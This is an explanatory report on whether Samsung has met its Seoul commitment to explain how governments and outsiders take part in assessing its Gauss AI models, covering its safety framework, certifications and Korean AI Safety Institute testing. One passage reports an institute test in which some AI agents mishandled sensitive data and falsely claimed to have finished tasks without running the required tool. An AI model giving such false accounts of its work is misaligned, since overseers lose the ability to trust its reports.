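# Samsung's Seoul commitment to explain how governments and outsiders take part in assessing its AI models

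## What Samsung promised, and whether the promise covers its models

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises about how companies develop and release the most capable AI systems. Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of phones, televisions and memory chips, was one of sixteen companies that accepted them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. In the last promise, Commitment VIII, each company undertakes to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders play in checking its AI models and its safety rules. Whether Samsung has given that explanation is a separate question from whether any outsider has checked its models.

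Britain and South Korea hosted the summit six months after the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists signatories including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, with Naver the only Korean company besides Samsung. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, addressed the summit by video on the day of the signing. In Asia Business Daily's account, *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit*, he promised active cooperation with the global community on safe and inclusive AI but did not discuss who would test Samsung's models.

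Each signatory committed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In this framework, a company states which risks it would refuse to run, how it will measure them and what it will do if a model comes too close to posing them. The commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline and do not appoint anyone to judge whether a company has kept its word.

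### The wording of Commitment VIII

In Commitment VIII, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all," external actors take part in assessing the risks of their models and systems, the adequacy of their safety frameworks, and their adherence to those frameworks. The words "such as" before "governments, civil society, academics, and the public" leave the list of external actors open, so a paid testing firm would count too. These quotations come from the plain-text copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI governance documents.

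These three tasks have different requirements. Assessing a model's risks takes access to the model and time to test it, for instance to see whether it will give a novice usable help with a dangerous pathogen. Judging a published framework takes only the document and some knowledge of the subject, so a university group could do it without asking Samsung. Checking adherence is an auditor's job, and the auditor would need internal records showing which tests the company ran, who saw the results and whether a release went ahead over somebody's objection. A company might well invite outsiders to do the testing but not the audit. Because the sentence joins the three tasks with "and", an explanation that covers only the testing is incomplete.

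Commitment VIII requires a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, so a company can meet it without involving anyone. Samsung could have complied in full by publishing one sentence: "No person or body outside Samsung assesses the risks of our AI models, the adequacy of our safety framework or our adherence to it." If Samsung had instead given every model to a government laboratory to assess and never mentioned it, the company would have done far more for safety but still broken the commitment.

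### Where the signatories did promise outside involvement

Samsung could keep Commitment VIII by announcing that it uses no outsiders, but for a company with a frontier model, that would also be an admission that it had neglected the document's preamble. There the signatories affirm that they will follow current best practices, starting with "internal and external red-teaming" of frontier models for severe and novel threats. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The signatories also undertake to give third parties an incentive to find and report vulnerabilities. Neither item carries a qualifier.

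The numbered commitments are weaker. Under Commitment I, a company's risk assessments should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or home governments. If no outsider has tested the model, there are no such results to consider, so it is hard to say that the company has broken the commitment.

Commitment II deals with thresholds, the levels of risk that a company would treat as intolerable. Companies should define these with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. Samsung's home government is South Korea's, because that is where the company has its headquarters. Commitment II does not specify who else counts as a trusted actor. Under Commitment VII, on transparency, a company may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree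 disproportionate to the benefit. It should still share the fuller version with trusted actors, such as its home government or a body that government appoints.

The commitments use "should" for outside evaluations, outside input on thresholds and confidential sharing, but the duty to explain falls directly under the words "They will". So the firmest language about outsiders in the eight numbered commitments concerns describing their role, which is also the easiest thing for a company to do.

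### Could Samsung have explained itself in private?

Commitment VIII does not specify whom a company must tell. Commitment VII promises *public* transparency, but only on the implementation of Commitments I to VI. The heading over both calls for companies to be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". Samsung could therefore argue that a letter to the Korean ministry of science would satisfy Commitment VIII.

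The argument is weak, though not absurd. The private channel in Commitment VII exists for details too sensitive to publish, and whether a university or a state institute assesses Samsung's models is hardly that sensitive. Under the preamble, signatories are also to demonstrate that they have acted in accordance with all eight commitments "by publishing a safety framework". And Commitment VIII lists the public among the external actors. A private letter could tell the ministry what part the public plays in Samsung's assessments, but it would leave the public uninformed. At best, such a letter would meet the wording of the commitment but defeat its purpose, and nobody outside the ministry could check that it existed.

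### Does Samsung have a frontier model?

A more serious defence is that Commitment VIII never applied to Samsung. The signatories define frontier AI as general-purpose AI that performs many kinds of task well and matches or exceeds the abilities of "the most advanced models". They also say that every mention of AI models or systems in the commitments refers only to frontier ones. On this reading, a company without a frontier model has nothing to explain under Commitment VIII.

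But Samsung did sign. Its name is on the list with no footnote or reservation, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, praised the companies for "all agreeing to the same commitments on AI safety". The UK government also announced that the companies would "each" publish a framework if they had not already done so, which would have been inaccurate if a signatory could owe nothing.

Read strictly, the definition covers only the most advanced models, which change every few months. A company could be bound in March, fall out of scope in April because a competitor had released a better model, and return in June. Few of the sixteen companies could have counted on staying in scope for a whole year, so it would be odd for them to promise lasting frameworks. The commitment makes more sense if models near the frontier also count. Models well behind it would still be excluded, so whether the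 commitment covers Samsung's models depends on how capable they are.

Those models belong to a family named Gauss. Samsung (2023) presented the first generation that November, with separate models for text, code and images, and this was the generation it had when it signed in Seoul. The Decoder's *Samsung has a large language model too and it's called Gauss* described Gauss as a family for use on devices and said that at the time it served mainly to make Samsung's employees more productive.

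Samsung unveiled Gauss2, its second-generation model, on 21 November 2024 (Asia Business Daily, *Smarter 'Gaus' Released... Samsung Electronics Unveils 2nd Generation Generative AI Model*, 2024). It was still the newest generation Samsung had announced when the Paris deadline arrived less than three months later. Gauss2 handles text, code and images together and comes in three versions. Compact is small enough to run on devices, and Balanced balances performance and speed. Supreme builds on Balanced with a "mixture of experts" design, which saves computation by using only the most suitable parts of the model for each task. Samsung (2024) claimed that the two larger versions equalled or beat leading *open-source* models on key measures, in several languages and in coding, and ran 1.5 to 3 times faster.

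Samsung compared Gauss2 only with models that anyone can download, but the standard in the commitments is the most advanced models of any kind. The announcement gives no parameter count (the number of learned values in a model, a rough measure of its size), benchmark names or scores. Samsung did describe office uses in detail. As of November 2024, about 60 percent of the software developers in its device division used a coding assistant built on Gauss. Other staff used a chat service for summaries, translation and emails, and call centres had been using Gauss since August to sort and summarise customers' calls.

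Information about later versions comes mostly from reporters. *Samsung develops its own Agentic AI tools and improves Gauss AI models* (Shaik, 2025) relays a Korean report of three newer models, Gauss 2.3, Gauss 2.3 Think and Gauss O Flash. Samsung was using them for a tool that lets employees build AI agents, and Gauss also ran an internal search service that was still in beta.

A year after that, the website SammyGuru found more model names in the code of a test version of Samsung's phone software. TecStudio's *One UI 9.5 revela pistas de um modelo Gauss 4* (2026) lists Gauss 4 E2B, Gauss 3.8 3B, GaussA 26B-A4B and several builds of GaussA 30B. Under the field's usual naming conventions, "E2B" would mean about 2 billion effective parameters, and "26B-A4B" would mean 26 billion in total, with 4 billion used for any one request. Samsung has not confirmed that it follows those conventions.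 It also has not said what each model does, as Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026) noted on 20 November 2026.

The same hidden menu offers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini models alongside Samsung's own. SammyGuru guesses, plausibly, that Samsung's engineers use the menu to compare how agents perform with different models. Samsung has not published such a comparison, which would give outsiders the information they need to determine whether the promise covers its models.

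Samsung's choice of AI tools for its own staff is better evidence of how Gauss compares with outside models. Until the middle of 2026, Samsung let its staff use only Gauss, with limits (곽, 2026, *삼성전자, 외부 AI 허용…임원 합숙 교육도 실시*). In April and May 2026 it tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 2,500 employees. It opened all three to its device division from 12 June (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 12일부터 챗GPT·제미나이·클로드 도입...AX 본격화*), and said it would continue to develop Gauss alongside them (김, *삼성전자, 챗GPT 업무에 쓴다…외부 AI 공식 도입*). Samsung had banned such services in 2023 after staff reportedly typed sensitive data into ChatGPT, and it would have had less reason to allow them again if Gauss had been as good, though other factors, such as employees' preferences, may also have influenced the decision.

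Samsung's phones also depend on other companies' AI. IBTimes UK's *Your Next Galaxy Phone Will Be Smarter Than Ever* (2026) reported in January 2026 that Samsung planned to have its Galaxy AI features on about 800 million mobile devices that year, up from 400 million, and that Google's Gemini powered much of Galaxy AI. Samsung worked with the American company Perplexity AI on the new version of its voice assistant, Bixby, according to Khaleej Times' *Creative studio and more* (2026).

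Samsung's reliance on Gemini suggests that Gauss is not a frontier model. But the commitments cover frontier systems as well as models, and deployment as well as development. A phone assistant that runs on Gemini is arguably a system with frontier capabilities, and Samsung deploys it. The likely reply is that the signatories made promises about "their" models and systems, and that Gemini belongs to Google, which signed the same document and has its own duty to explain. That reply is convincing for the risks of the underlying model, but less so for whatever Samsung adds, such as an assistant's access to a user's calendar and messages, because Google cannot assess that part alone.

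Gauss is very probably not frontier AI, so under the narrow reading Samsung does not have to explain who assesses its risks. But the evidence is indirect, and only Samsung could confirm this. The narrow reading is a weaker reason to exempt Samsung from the other two parts of Commitment VIII, which concern the framework. Samsung promised to publish one, and Commitment I calls for risk assessment before deployment and, where appropriate, before training, so a company that hopes to build frontier AI needs its framework before it has a frontier model. A company with no such plans could have said that it had no frontier model and that the commitments did not at present apply to it. Samsung instead published a five-page *AI Safety Framework* for on-device AI, meaning AI that runs on the phone or appliance itself.

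### The pledge of the following day

Samsung also signed a second document in Seoul that is easy to confuse with the first. Fourteen companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge on 22 May 2024. It is a broader statement on responsible AI that also covers support for start-ups, training and access for disadvantaged groups.

The safety promises in the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) apply to AI models in general, not only to frontier AI, so Samsung cannot argue that Gauss is too modest to count under this pledge. The full text is in "The World and Japan" Database, a Japanese archive of diplomatic documents.

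The companies promise to consider the results of external evaluations "where appropriate", such as those by a home government's body "like an AI Safety Institute". They also promise to collaborate more closely with networks of such institutes, academia and civil society, including by sharing good practice in safety testing and red teaming. South Korea opened such an institute in November 2024. But the pledge does not require a company to submit a model to an institute or, unlike Commitment VIII, to tell anyone whether outsiders take part in assessing its models.

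Eight companies, including Samsung and Naver, appear on both original lists. Four other Korean companies, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, joined the pledge but were not among the sixteen that had signed the frontier commitments the day before. A Korean technology company could evidently take part in the summit's business programme without accepting those commitments, so it is harder to treat Samsung's signature on them as a formality.

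On its *AI Ethics* page, last updated on 26 June 2026, Samsung says it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled its commitments under that pledge at the Paris summit, "including the announcement of its AI Safety Framework". But the pledge does not require anyone to publish a framework and sets no Paris deadline. Both obligations come from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung does not name on the page.

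## What Samsung's own documents say about outsiders

Samsung published its *AI Safety Framework* around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. This was the obvious place to explain outsiders' role, because the signatories had agreed to publish a framework to show that they were acting on all eight commitments. The five-page framework describes how Samsung's staff vet data, test models and fix faults. Samsung does not mention any government body, university, testing firm or other outsider that takes part in this work, but it also does not state that none do.

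### How Samsung tests its models

The framework covers on-device AI in consumer electronics. Its stated aims are to protect users' privacy, keep AI systems reliable and guard against malicious attacks. These are sensible aims for a television or a phone, but models small enough to run on such devices are the least likely to be frontier models. The framework may not apply to Balanced and Supreme, the two larger versions of Gauss2. Samsung writes that "each AI model" undergoes a safety assessment, but because the document is about on-device AI, it is unclear whether that phrase includes models that don't run on devices.

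Samsung divides the work into two processes. In the first, data and model governance, staff specify the data they need, monitor its collection, verify it and register it. They then track it with a "data card", a short standard record of a dataset. They track models with similar "model cards" and assess each model for fairness, transparency and accountability. Some AI developers publish their model cards, which lets outsiders see what tests the developer ran. Samsung does not say in the framework whether anyone outside the company will see its cards.

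The second process, safety evaluation and red teaming, has four phases:

1. **Planning.** Samsung's evaluators decide which threats to test for through "internal review" with the developers of the model and the system.
2. **Analysis and design.** They assess the model's risks, choose benchmarks and other models to compare it with, and design attacks on it.
3. **Evaluation and testing.** They run manual and automated tests in an isolated environment, so as not to disturb the live system. They send interim reports to the development teams and ask for feedback on the goals of the testing as well as the results.
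4. **Operation and maintenance.** After the final report, the evaluation team plans a re-assessment to check that the developers have dealt with the vulnerabilities. The developers choose the remedy, such as retraining the model or deploying a safer one.

The model's developers therefore have a say in three of the four phases. This is a reasonable way to find and fix faults, since they know the model best, but it is also why someone independent should assess it too. The red team might include hired outsiders, but Samsung does not say who is on it.

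The nearest thing to an outside contribution is Samsung's use of public benchmarks, which are published sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Samsung uses them to measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. The researchers who write the benchmarks do not assess Samsung's models, because Samsung picks the benchmarks, runs them and reads the scores itself. The framework does not name the benchmarks or give the scores. If it did both, outsiders could at least compare Samsung's models with others.

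An operational team monitors whether the company carries out the framework. The AI Strategy Team manages the safety processes with other departments and updates them as laws and regulations change. Governments can therefore influence the framework by passing laws, but that does not mean any government has judged whether the framework is adequate.

| What Commitment VIII asks about | What Samsung writes in the framework | Outsider named |
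|---|---|---|
| Risks of models and systems | Staff assess each model with public benchmarks and red teaming | None |
| Adequacy of the framework | The AI Strategy Team updates processes in response to laws and regulations | None |
| Adherence to the framework | An operational team monitors execution, and the evaluation team plans re-assessments | None |

Samsung also sets no thresholds for severe risks, although the signatories promised them in Commitment II. It does not identify any result that would make it withhold a model. An outside auditor could therefore confirm that the evaluation team had retested a model, but could not determine whether Samsung had broken its own rules by releasing it.

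Samsung does not appear to have published a later version of its framework. Its 2026 sustainability report describes a framework for on-device products with the same structure as in 2025: two core processes and four core components (Samsung, 2026).

### METR's classification

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023 and tracks the ones companies publish. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* analyses twelve of them, including Naver's. Samsung appears only in a footnote, alongside IBM, as having published a similar document in response to the Seoul commitments. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Samsung under "Other companies" and records that it has published an on-device framework.

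METR does not explain why it left Samsung off the main list, but the most likely reason is that Samsung's framework does not cover severe risks. Of the nine elements METR looks for, the framework lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and measures against theft of a model's weights, the learned values that make it work. Several of the twelve listed policies also lack some of these. METR finds that all twelve include accountability, which it defines as an intention to set up both internal and external oversight, while Samsung describes only internal oversight.

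METR links Samsung's framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whereas Samsung links it to the business pledge. METR is cataloguing documents here, not judging whether companies have kept their promises.

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that also signed the commitments, promises an "annual external review" of its framework to ensure that it is adequate. The passage METR quotes gives the frequency and purpose of the review but does not name the reviewer. Samsung could have addressed the adequacy of its own framework in a similarly short sentence.

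### Summits, standards and committees

In *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, the ethics page which it last updated in June 2026, Samsung claims to collaborate continuously with industry, academia, civil society and governments "through participation in AI summits". It made almost the same claim in an earlier document, *AI Ethics Principles*.

This comes closest to the language of Commitment VIII, but it doesn't explain how governments and outsiders take part in assessing Samsung's models. The page describes three summits, at Bletchley Park, in Seoul and in Paris, the last of them sixteen months before the update. Samsung does not claim that anyone at these meetings assessed its models, its framework or its conduct, and attending a summit does not give a government or a civil-society group access to a company's models or test records.

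The standards work that Samsung describes is more regular. The company takes part in the joint subcommittee on AI of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It also belongs to a forum led by the Korean government, where experts from universities, research institutes and companies discuss AI policy and promote standards, including criteria for evaluating whether AI is trustworthy. By helping outsiders write such criteria, Samsung may well improve the tests that the whole industry uses. But Commitment VIII is about whether outsiders help apply them to Samsung's own models.

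Samsung gives more detail about risks on this page than in the framework. It lists misuse of generated results, leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias and "dangerous information" among the risks its safety process covers, and mentions an AI Red Team. "Dangerous information" might include help with weapons, which would be a severe risk, but Samsung does not define the term. The teams it names in its account of AI oversight are its own.

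The sustainability report has two pages on AI ethics and adds more about who oversees the work. Samsung writes there that its AI Strategy Team follows regulations and standards around the world through unnamed "external channels", and that important issues from its internal AI ethics council go to the board's Sustainability Committee. That committee includes all of Samsung's independent directors, who numbered five at the end of March 2026. On its ethics page, however, Samsung writes that such issues go to an AI Strategy Committee chaired by the chief executive.

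The difference matters because independent directors have some distance from the managers who want to release a product. But they are still directors of Samsung, so they are hardly external actors in the sense of Commitment VIII. The committee may also hear about important issues without examining a model.

In the same report, Samsung explains outside checks on other subjects in the kind of detail that Commitment VIII calls for on AI. It says that independent firms audited 122 direct suppliers and 39 second-tier suppliers in 2025 against the standard of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry coalition, and that auditors visit the largest direct suppliers every two years. It also names TÜV Nord and UL Solutions as outside certifiers of product security. In its account of AI governance and risk management, by contrast, Samsung names only its own committees and teams, apart from repeating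 the line about summits.

The report also has a table of the groups Samsung consults and the topics that interest each one. The topics for governments include fair trade, workplace safety and business ethics, while those for charities and international organisations include human rights and the environment. AI safety is not on either list. Members of the public can report security flaws in Samsung's products through an online portal, but Samsung presents it as a channel for product security and does not mention problems such as a model that gives dangerous advice.

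### The November 2024 conference

Samsung had also reported on its safety work in person, at a conference on trustworthy and safe AI that South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT held in Seoul on 26 November 2024. More than 200 people from large companies, start-ups and research attended. Samsung, Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research described how they were carrying out the business pledge. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*, they covered risk management plans, research on technology and internal governance. The article does not separate Samsung's presentation from the other five.

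Someone from Samsung may have mentioned outside testers while describing its risk management, but the presentation could not have been a full explanation under Commitment VIII. The companies were reporting on a different pledge, and Samsung did not publish its framework until about three months later, so nobody could yet have explained how outsiders judged the framework's adequacy or Samsung's adherence to it. An explanation given only at a conference, with no published text, would also be of little use to anyone who was not there.

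### What the outside certificates cover

Outside bodies have examined some of Samsung's AI. Samsung reports on the ethics page that in 2023 its appliance business became the first in Korea to obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Korea Standards Association awarded the certificate on 15 June. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Home Appliance Division Obtains Korea's First 'AI Management System Certification'* reported that the association checked whether the business properly managed security, fairness, transparency, and the quality of its data and systems, from product planning to disposal.

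The standard, ISO/IEC (2023), came out on 18 December 2023, six months after the award ceremony, so the auditors presumably worked from a draft. On its ethics page, Samsung mentions neither a draft nor a later audit against the final text.

The certificate is still evidence that an outsider looked at how part of the company handles AI. But ISO/IEC's requirements are for establishing, maintaining and improving a management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities an organisation uses to run its AI work. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing risk without testing whether a given model is dangerous. A Samsung official made much the same distinction in 2023, telling reporters that the certificate covered "the entire management system beyond individual solutions".

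This kind of audit is closer to checking adherence than to testing a model's risks. But the association could not have checked adherence to the *AI Safety Framework*, because Samsung published it about twenty months later. The association also awarded the certificate only to the appliance business, and did so before Samsung presented Gauss.

The association has also tested individual appliances for its "AI+" certificate. It checks whether the software is reliable, secure and fit for its function, and inspects the company's quality system on site, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics System Air Conditioner Obtains 'AI+ Certification' from Korea Standards Association*. Samsung held 17 of these certificates by March 2026. That month, Nemko, a Norwegian certification company, awarded its AI Trust Mark to Samsung's remote diagnosis service for appliances, as Asia Business Daily's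 *Samsung Electronics' 'Remote Diagnosis for Home Appliances' Service Becomes First in Korea* reported. The service predicts refrigerant leaks and detects refrigerator doors that are not fully closed.

Each of these systems does one narrow job, unlike the general-purpose AI in the commitments, so a refrigerator's certificate is no evidence about whether Gauss would help someone make a weapon.

The certificates do, however, weaken Samsung's best defence of the framework. Commitment VIII allows a company to involve no outsiders, so Samsung could argue that readers can infer from those five pages, which mention only its own staff, that nobody else takes part. But Samsung wrote the framework for consumer electronics, which include home appliances, and the association had already given "AI+" certificates to 14 types of Samsung's AI appliances and services by June 2023. The framework mentions none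 of this. Since Samsung left out outsiders who had taken part, readers cannot safely conclude from its silence that nobody outside the company has tested Gauss.

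## What the record of outside testing shows

The outsider best placed to test Gauss is the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI), which opened on 27 November 2024, six months after Samsung signed the commitments in Seoul. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a research body under the Ministry of Science and ICT. Press accounts of its work mention a test of a model made by Kakao, the Korean internet company, but no test of a Samsung model. They don't name most of the models the institute has tested, so Gauss could be among them.

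### How the institute gets models to test

Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples of risks that the institute thinks need managing at national level, including models that could help someone develop or acquire chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight. Samsung's framework does not cover severe risks like these, so a test by the institute would add a good deal to what Samsung says it does itself.

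Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* lists helping Korean AI companies become more competitive and expand abroad among the institute's purposes, so the institute is not a neutral inspector. Companies may cooperate more readily with a body that wants them to succeed, but its interest in their success is also a reason to want its results made public.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute cannot make a company hand over a model. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, 김 (2026) interviewed the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, a week before its second anniversary. Kim said that the institute does not approve or halt releases, but supplies evidence that companies and the government decide how to use. He said that access to models was still a problem, because companies do not grant it just because the institute wants to test something. He wants to secure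 access through diplomacy and changes to the rules.

How much testers need a developer's help depends on who can use the model. If a developer lets anyone download a model, the institute can test it without asking, and its evaluations have included open-source models. If the public can use a model through a website, testers can at least send it questions. Samsung's employees have been the main users of Gauss, so a thorough test would almost certainly need Samsung's help.

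The institute also evaluates models for a government project to build Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. But Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research led the five teams that the government chose for the project in August 2025, so the institute would not have evaluated Gauss as part of it.

Samsung does have a formal link with the institute, as a founding member of the AI Safety Consortium, a group of 24 organisations formed in November 2024. Korea AISI's *Collaboration* presents the consortium as a way to produce practical research. The institute also offers Korean companies, universities and research institutes a place to share information on safety technology and policy, and to cooperate on staff, technology and infrastructure.

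A member could do all of that without giving the institute a model. If membership included access, Kim probably would not have called access an unsolved problem two years later. Samsung's membership is therefore evidence that it talks to people who could test Gauss, and perhaps that it helps them develop their methods, but not that they have tested it.

### The 42 evaluations

Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute tested 42 models from Korea and abroad. 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that the institute published a list in May 2026 that gave little more than the models' names and the test categories. The article does not reproduce the list or say whether it includes a Samsung model.

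If Gauss is on the list, an outsider has tested at least one version of it, though readers would still not know what the tests found. If it is not, the institute may still have tested it after April 2026, and another outsider may have done so at any time.

There is a weak reason to expect that Gauss is not among the 42 models. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that the science ministry described the 42 as already released, and a model used mostly in-house may not count as released. However, the compact version of Gauss was designed to run on devices.

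The institute had kept its results private since it opened. Industry observers said it probably did not want to expose the gap between Korean models and those of big foreign companies. Kim has since promised to publish as much as possible about future evaluations unless the company concerned refuses, which still lets a company keep a poor result private. Kim also said that some models might stay anonymous at a company's request.

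The first detailed report shows how little such testing can reveal about any one company. On 15 June 2026, the institute published the results of a test it ran with its Singaporean counterpart to see whether AI agents leak data. Agents carry out tasks by using other software, for instance by looking up a record and emailing it to someone. Some agents did their assigned work well but handled sensitive information badly, and some claimed to have finished a task without running the tool it required.

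These findings are relevant to Samsung, which has built a tool that lets its employees create agents. But the models are labeled only A, B, C and so on in the report, so a buyer or regulator cannot tell from it which developer has the problem.

### What Kakao has done

Kakao's model Kanana is the exception to this secrecy. On 29 December 2025, the ministry published the results of a safety evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5, which the institute carried out with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that the evaluators used tools developed in Korea, and that Kanana scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks.

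The institute dates the earliest of its 42 evaluations to January 2025, although the headline calls this one South Korea's first. Kanana was presumably the first model whose results the institute was ready to publish.

The result is modest. Both rival models came out in mid-2024, about a year and a half before the ministry's announcement, so the comparison does not show how Kanana stood against the best models at that time. Scoring higher than another model also does not show that either is safe. Kim has said that a fixed set of questions cannot show what an agent will do once it has tools. He wants testers to watch agents complete whole tasks in a simulated environment, including cyberattacks, from searching for a weakness to reaching the final target. Such testing takes more computing power and money.

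The public knows who tested Kanana, which version they tested and how it compared with two named models. If Samsung had the same facts about Gauss, it could give them in a couple of sentences, and that would cover the testing part of Commitment VIII.

Kakao went further on 28 September 2026, when it agreed to supply the institute with models for testing before and after release. A company can time a single evaluation so that the results look good. A standing arrangement makes that harder, as long as the company must also submit models it would rather not have tested. Testing before release also leaves time to fix faults before they affect customers.

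In Seoul, Kakao signed only the business pledge, which does not include a commitment to explain outsiders' role in assessing models. Yet the public can find more information about outside testing of Kakao's models than Samsung's documents provide about outside testing of Gauss.

Foreign developers have also made agreements in Korea. OpenAI signed one with the institute on 17 June 2026 to exchange methods for testing high-risk uses and to run joint evaluations using the institute's Korean-language questions. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April and another with Anthropic on 18 June. The Anthropic agreement covers red teaming of agents and the risk of misuse in Korean. Samsung is not among the partners 이 lists, and it does not appear in Kim's account of the institute's main work, given five months later.

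Samsung may have a private agreement to cooperate, but that would not show that its models had been tested. Korean testing would be useful even for a company whose models had been tested abroad. Kim told 김 that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, so a score from a foreign test is a poor guide to how the model will behave for Korean users.

### Before release or before use?

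On 6 August 2026, the science ministry confirmed that South Korea had no system for checking AI models before release. Money Today reported that no Korean model had been evaluated before its launch. In November, however, Kim listed taking part in advance evaluations at Kakao and the National Assembly among the institute's achievements.

The dates explain part of this. Kakao's agreement on testing before release came seven weeks after the ministry's statement, so the institute could have tested an unreleased Kakao model in October or November. But Kim did not say when the work with Kakao took place, and it may have been something other than testing an unreleased model.

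The two statements may also describe different things, in which case both can be true. Kim was talking about evaluating AI before an organisation starts using it. The National Assembly, for example, might choose a model that has been on the market for a year and ask the institute to check it before staff start relying on it. That evaluation would take place before the Assembly deployed the model but long after the model's release.

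For Commitment VIII, testing a model before release is more valuable than testing it before use, because the results can change what the company releases. Testing before use can protect one customer, but others may already have the model by then. Neither Kim nor the ministry suggested that Samsung has given the institute an unreleased model.

Samsung banned outside AI services in 2023 for fear of leaks, so it has reason to be careful with access. The institute has asked the government for a testing site, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. The site's main purpose is to stop a dangerous test from spreading to other systems, but it might also reassure companies worried about their secrets. Until the site exists, the institute could send testers to Samsung's premises if Samsung agreed.

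### Does Korean law require Samsung to report?

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, very probably does not require Samsung to report risk assessments of Gauss to the government. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD. The Act gives the institute a legal basis.

One set of duties applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used where a mistake could seriously harm people's lives, safety or rights, such as in hiring. A guideline on these duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, tells companies to manage risks, protect users, provide human oversight and prepare ways to explain the system's results. Companies must also write and keep documents showing what they have done, which is different from sending those documents to the ministry. The office uses of Gauss that Samsung has described do not obviously count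 as high-impact.

Article 32 of the Act requires operators of systems trained with very large amounts of computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science minister. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

Samsung has not published the computation behind Gauss, but a rough estimate is possible. Training a model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. If the "GaussA 30B" found in Samsung's phone software has 30 billion parameters, as its name suggests, it would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach the threshold:

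10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴

Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, one of the larger training sets that any developer has disclosed. GaussA 30B is therefore very unlikely to qualify. The answer might change if Samsung has a far larger model that it has not announced.

Even for a model above the threshold, the minister would receive the company's own assessment. Officials would read it and might ask questions, but nobody outside the company would have tested the model.

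### Other possible testers

Safety institutes in several countries also test models together. Ten members, including South Korea, launched an international network for this in San Francisco in November 2024, and its first joint test used Meta's Llama 3, according to slides by Korea AISI. South Korea also took part in an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the exercise's aim as a better shared method of testing. A model that every institute can download is more convenient for this than one that a company keeps private.

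Comparisons of companies tend to focus on the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares outside testing before release at eight of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Samsung is not included, which reflects its position in the field more than its testing.

The same comparison cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is stricter than Commitment VIII. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Samsung was not on the EU's first list of signatories in August 2025.

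Samsung could also pay an outside company for testing. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) describes a visit to Selectstar, a Korean company that designs evaluations and red-teams the AI services its clients use. Such work is often confidential, so Samsung may have hired a firm like this without the public knowing. Commitment VIII would be most useful in that case, because only Samsung or the firm could reveal the arrangement.

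Academics have fewer ways to test Samsung's models. They can buy a Galaxy phone and try to get dangerous answers from its assistant, but Google's Gemini powers much of Galaxy AI, so those answers might not come from a Samsung model. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, may cover stealing data through an assistant but not getting it to explain how to make a poison. Samsung's framework, ethics page and sustainability report do not mention academic red teaming of Gauss or a bounty for dangerous answers.

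The public may soon play a larger part, whether or not Samsung helps. On 12 November 2026, the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangerous behaviour in AI. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its own evaluations and passes them to the companies concerned. It plans to open a reporting website to everyone, possibly in early 2027. If a volunteer reports a fault in a Samsung assistant, that report would be a limited form of outside assessment, covering one incident after release.

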